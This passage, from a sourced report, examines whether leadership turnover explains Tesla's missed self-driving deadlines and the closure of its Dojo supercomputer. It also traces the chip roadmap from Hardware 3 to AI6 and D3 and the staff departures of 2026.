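Only the coast-to-coast drive clearly slipped during a run of departures. Anderson, Hosein, Nistér and Lattner all left between the promise and the deadline. But turnover is a doubtful explanation for the delay, because new Teslas could not hold a lane when Musk made the promise. Musk said in early 2018 that Tesla could have done the drive, but only with code written specially for the route, which would have made it a longer version of the 2016 video.

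It is harder to judge whether turnover contributed to the missed 2020 robotaxi deadline. Musk's reorganization came a few weeks after he made the promise, and losing senior engineers probably hurt. But Karpathy stayed throughout and left 18 months after the deadline, so his exit doesn't explain the miss. Version 11 had also been slipping for at least a year while he was still in charge.

Tesla switched to an end-to-end network under Elluswamy. Earlier versions used neural networks to recognize the surroundings and relied heavily on hand-written rules to decide how to drive. Version 12 of FSD replaced most of those rules on city streets with a network that learned from video of human driving and turned camera images into steering and pedal commands. This was probably the largest technical change since the break with Mobileye, and Tesla made it less than two years after its best-known AI scientist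 left.

Keeping Elluswamy in charge of the software did not make Tesla's forecasts any better, though. In the summer of 2025, Musk said robotaxis would be available to half the US population by the end of the year, but Tesla was serving only a handful of cities when The Standard recalled the forecast a year later. In October 2025, the company still expected to be in eight to ten metro areas by year-end, including some in Nevada, Florida and Arizona, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

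The fleet also stayed small for most of its first year. Tesla opened rides without safety staff to the public in Austin in January 2026, but Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported that in late May the company had only 42 robotaxis registered in Texas, while Waymo had 577. A week later, only about 20 were running unsupervised, according to 刘 (2026) in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*. Musk had planned on 500 in Austin by the end of 2025. Some observers blamed the software, and Musk had said he was waiting for version 15 of FSD before expanding.

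The service has grown quickly since then. In September Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. By 17 November Tesla had 1,507 driverless cars registered in Texas, overtaking Waymo's 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, so Tesla's count overstates the size of its service by an unknown amount.

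Elluswamy told investors in October that the Cybercab would start in Dallas the next month, and it did. According to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Tesla was by then also serving Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami with Model Ys, as well as the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers still supervise the cars. Counting Dallas and Fort Worth as one, that makes eight metro areas, none in Nevada or Arizona. Tesla thus reached the low end of its 2025 target nearly a year late.

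On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Waymo has driven more than 200 million. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether its total includes supervised driving. It may well, because the driverless total was just under 2 million miles at the end of September, based on figures in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

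Customers who bought FSD for their own cars are still waiting for the robotaxi software. Elluswamy said in October that they would get it with version 15, "somewhere around Q2 next year". Lambert reported that on the same call, Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about when owners of Hardware 3, the computer it began fitting in 2019, would learn whether Tesla would replace it for free. Hardware 3 can't run the unsupervised version they had paid for.

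## Why did Tesla keep losing its chip leaders?

Jim Keller, Ganesh Venkataramanan and Pete Bannon led Tesla's chip design for most of the past decade, and all three have left. Their exits have no documented common cause. Keller left after a little over two years, in April 2018, to work on processors full-time at Intel. Venkataramanan left in November 2023 after about seven years, and the reason has not been made public. Bannon left in August 2025 after more than nine years, when Elon Musk closed the supercomputer project Bannon was running. All three stayed longer than most of the people who ran the software.

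### Why a carmaker hired processor designers

A self-driving program needs computers to train neural networks and to run them. Training fits a network to data, in Tesla's case video from customers' cars, and usually happens in a data center. Running the trained network is called inference, and a car has to do it many times a second on limited power. After its break with Mobileye in 2016, Tesla used Nvidia processors for both. Designing its own chip would let Tesla leave out whatever its networks didn't need and make it less dependent on a supplier's prices and plans.

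According to *Tesla's Autopilot Ambitions Just Took Another Big Hit* (Meyer, 2018), Keller had designed the Athlon and Ryzen processors at AMD and the A4 and A5 chips at Apple. A group of AMD chip architects followed him to Tesla, as did Bannon, who had worked with him at PA Semi, a chip designer that Apple bought. Tesla told Electrek that Bannon had been building processors since 1984 and had worked on Apple's chips from the A5 to the A9.

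Keller joined in January 2016, six months before Mobileye announced the split, so Tesla was probably considering its own chip while it was still publicly committed to Mobileye's. Electrek guessed this in 2016, but Musk didn't confirm the project until about two years later. He said Keller's hardware would be "the best in the world".

Keller left before anyone outside Tesla could test that claim. Tesla said that microprocessors were his "core passion" and that he could now focus on them "exclusively". His job had spread well beyond chips to include the cars' low-voltage electronics, infotainment and, for his last ten months, the driving software. The explanation is believable, and Andrej Karpathy gave a similar one for his own departure four years later, but it came from Tesla and not from Keller.

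Carrier Management discussed the Autopilot team's turnover in the context of a "fierce war" for self-driving engineers. That context fits Sterling Anderson's departure better than Keller's, because Keller returned to general chip design. However, Keller's new employer, Intel, already owned Mobileye, Tesla's former supplier.

### The driving computer of 2019

Tesla launched its first in-house driving computer, Hardware 3 (also known as AI3), in April 2019, a year after Keller left, according to 刘 (2026) in *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD*, an article in a Chinese business daily. A chip Tesla designed itself replaced Nvidia's.

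A new processor usually takes several years to design and test, so Keller's team must have done much of the work before he left. But Bannon and Venkataramanan had both been there for more than two of those years. Venkataramanan set up Tesla's AI hardware and silicon teams in 2016, according to *Tesla’s push into supercomputers, potentially worth $500 billion in added market value* (Ludlow and Gurman, 2023). Tesla lost its most famous chip designer but kept enough of the people around him to finish the processor, whereas its software team did not have that continuity in 2017.

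Bannon also ran the hardware team when AI4, the computer in Tesla's current cars, came out. That continuity didn't guarantee that the chips would be good enough. Musk conceded in April 2026 that AI3 can't run unsupervised FSD because it has only an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data. Turnover doesn't explain that shortfall well, since Tesla sold customers the promise of unsupervised FSD before it knew how large its networks would have to be.

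### What Dojo was for

Dojo was Tesla's attempt to build its own training computer as well. A training computer runs video from customers' cars through a network, measures how far the output is from the desired answer, and adjusts the network's settings slightly, repeating this a vast number of times. Tesla then sends the finished network to the cars in a software update, and each car's chip runs it.

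The two jobs call for different chips. The computer in a car runs a finished network by itself. Training a large network takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the connections between them matter about as much as the speed of each one. Tesla designed a chip called the D1 for training and arranged the chips in five-by-five grids with very fast links, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Scraps Dojo Supercomputer Project* (2025). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the chips.

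Musk first spoke of Dojo in 2019, and Tesla presented it in detail in 2021. The first system, installed in 2022, had around 3,000 D1 chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Tesla loses Dojo supercomputer project lead*. In July 2023 Tesla said it had started production of Dojo, and Musk planned to spend more than $1 billion on the project by the end of 2024. Morgan Stanley estimated that Dojo could add $500 billion to Tesla's market value.

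Venkataramanan, who had come from AMD, led Dojo for five years. He left in November 2023, while Tesla was still expanding the project. The company had just installed Dojo hardware at a central site in Palo Alto. At least one other team member also left. Ludlow and Gurman could not learn why, and Tesla did not answer their questions.

Bannon then took over Dojo, and for the next 20 months he was responsible for both the car chip and the data center chip. CNBC's *Tesla exec leading development of chip tech and Dojo supercomputer is leaving* (2025) gives his title as vice president of hardware design engineering and says he reported directly to Musk.

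Dojo never freed Tesla from Nvidia. Tesla had trained its networks on Nvidia machines before Dojo. BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end* points out that even the first Dojo computer combined D1 chips with Nvidia's graphics processors, the type of chip used for most AI training. In January 2024, two months after Venkataramanan left, Musk said that Tesla was following "the dual path of Nvidia and Dojo". He called Dojo "a long shot" worth taking because the payoff could be very high.

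### Did the departures kill Dojo?

On 23 July 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla wanted Dojo 3, a future training chip, and AI6, a future inference chip, to be "basically the same chip". He still expected a second Dojo cluster to be running "at scale" in 2026. That month Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make the AI6.

Tesla ended the project about two weeks later. Bloomberg's *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort* cited people familiar with the matter, who said that Musk had ordered the shutdown and that Bannon was leaving. About 20 of the staff had recently gone to DensityAI, which Venkataramanan had founded with two other former Tesla employees, Bill Chang and Ben Floering. The startup is developing chips, hardware and software for AI data centers. Tesla was moving the rest of the team to other computing projects and planned to rely more on Nvidia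 and AMD for computing power.

Musk confirmed the change the next day. He wrote that it made no sense for Tesla to split its resources between "two quite different AI chip designs", and that AI5, AI6 and their successors would be "excellent for inference and at least pretty good for training". Two days later he added that "all paths converged to AI6" and that the second Dojo was "an evolutionary dead end". He also said he had had to make "some tough personnel choices".

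Musk did not mention the engineers who had gone to DensityAI, so any link between their departure and his decision is an inference. The timing makes a link seem plausible, because Musk had been talking about a second cluster for 2026 only weeks earlier, and a team that loses 20 people to its former boss's startup may not be able to deliver one.

But Musk had doubted the project in public for a year and a half, and he had suggested merging the two chip lines before anyone reported the exodus. His doubts could also have driven people out, because an engineer whose chief executive calls the project a long shot has a good reason to join a startup doing the same kind of work. This is a weaker explanation for Venkataramanan, who left before Musk made that remark, unless Musk had already been saying it privately.

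Doubts about Dojo probably came first, and the departures may have determined when Tesla ended the project. Musk's stated reason, that two chip designs divided Tesla's resources, is consistent with both, because those resources include engineers. Knowing the size of the Dojo team would help show how much the departures mattered, since losing 20 people would hurt a team of 60 far more than a team of 300.

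It is also unclear whether Bannon resigned over the closure or Musk pushed him out. Musk's phrase "tough personnel choices" sounds like a dismissal, but he may have meant the reassigned engineers. Bannon didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

### The chips since Bannon

Tesla's plans have changed several times since then. The table lists the main chips and who led the work on each. A dash means no one is named in the reports on that chip.

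| Chip | Purpose | Who led the hardware | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI3 (Hardware 3) | Cars | Keller, then Bannon | In older cars |
| AI4 | Cars | Bannon | In current cars |
| D1 | Training, in Dojo | Venkataramanan, then Bannon | Project closed in August 2025 |
| AI4.5 | Cars | – | Reportedly scrapped |
| AI5 | Cars at first, now Optimus and training | Bannon until August 2025, then – | Design finished; volume production due in 2027 |
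| AI6 | Optimus and data centers | Bannon until August 2025, then – | In development |
| D3 (Dojo 3) | Training | – | In development |

Tesla finalized AI5's design and sent it to the factory, a step called tape-out, in April 2026. By Lambert's count, this was nearly two years behind Musk's original timeline. If so, the chip was already more than a year late when Bannon left, so his exit can't have caused most of the delay.

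Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026) describes the same tape-out as early, presumably against a more recent schedule. Musk said the engineers "had to work every weekend for six months straight", including holidays, and that he was there with them each weekend. Those six months came after Bannon left, so Musk seems to have supervised the end of the design closely, much as he took charge of part of the software team in 2019. Working every weekend could well make people leave, though none of the engineers who left has publicly blamed it.

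Tesla's cars won't benefit from AI5 soon. In November 2025 Musk indicated that Tesla would not have the chip in volume until mid-2027, so the Cybercab would have to launch with AI4 (Electrek, 2025). EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* gives April 2027 as the planned start of volume production. On 22 November 2026, when someone asked on X when new cars would get AI5, Musk answered that it was going to Optimus. Cars "will remain at AI4", he wrote, which was "enough to solve superhuman driving" (Faisal (2026), in *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*). Tesla also intends to use AI5 in its training clusters, in line with Musk's idea of one chip for both jobs.

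Tesla had planned a smaller step for its cars, called AI4.5. In April 2026 Musk promised that it would have twice AI4's memory and about 10% more computing power and bandwidth, with production from mid-2027. In November he cut the planned memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes because prices had risen so much. About ten days later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Musk had scrapped the chip.

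Tesla cancelled its AI4.5 chip because of a memory-bandwidth bottleneck, according to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The summary contains no link between the cancellation and a shortage of staff. According to the summary, Tesla is now studying how it could adapt AI5 and AI6 for cars, which is hard to reconcile with what Musk had just told owners. Tesla's Chinese office did not respond when 刘 asked about the cancellation.

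Tesla has since revived Dojo. When Musk closed the project, he said that Dojo 3 "arguably lives on" as a board full of AI6 chips. Electrek reported that his post about the AI5 tape-out listed AI6 and Dojo 3 as separate items. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* (November 2026) describes a later Tesla roadmap that includes a dedicated training chip, the D3, which the company wants to use in space.

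Fifteen months after Musk said that two different designs made no sense, Tesla again has two. Either its resources have grown or dividing them was never the only problem. The D3 lends some support to his claim that the second Dojo was a technical dead end. The older architecture relied on fast memory built into the processor, and Tesla has dropped that in favor of several smaller chips joined with separate stacks of memory.

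### The departures of 2026

DensityAI kept hiring from Tesla after Dojo closed. Shishuang Sun, Tesla's senior director of AI hardware design, joined DensityAI in July 2026 to work on system hardware and packaging, which means mounting a chip so that power can get in and heat can get out. DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026) also reported the move.

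Sun first joined Tesla while Keller was there, then spent just over two years at Waymo before returning in January 2021 to work on both Dojo and the Autopilot computers. Tesla promoted him to senior director in April 2025, four months before it closed Dojo. Lambert treats his exit as a sign of "continued bleeding", and it is certainly awkward for Tesla, which still has to turn the AI5 design into working hardware. But Sun stayed for almost a year after Dojo closed and left about three months after the tape-out, a natural time to change jobs. He has given no public reason for leaving.

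Raj Jegannathan's exit is harder to classify. He was a vice president who reported to Musk, and he built and ran the GPU clusters that Tesla uses to train FSD, according to IT之家's *任职13年后，特斯拉AI基础设施副总裁杰加纳坦正式离职* (2026). Those clusters became more important after Dojo ended. He left after 13 years and became chief technology officer of Chronoscale, a cloud infrastructure company.

By the time he announced his departure in February 2026, however, Jegannathan was running Tesla's North American sales, a job he had taken the year before (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla IT Executive Leaves Months After Being Named to Sales Role* (2026)). That job had also seen a lot of turnover, and Tesla's deliveries had fallen for two years in a row, so his exit may have had more to do with car sales than with AI.

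Tesla has also hired Gary Jiang, who spent nearly 18 years in manufacturing at Intel, as director of Terafab, the chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are planning in Texas. *Tesla taps Intel 18A veteran to lead Terafab chip project in Texas* (Li, 2026) calls this the first publicly identified senior appointment to the project. Jiang's job is manufacturing, though, and it is unclear who has led chip design since Bannon left. Musk congratulated the "chip design team" in his post about the AI5 tape-out but named no one.
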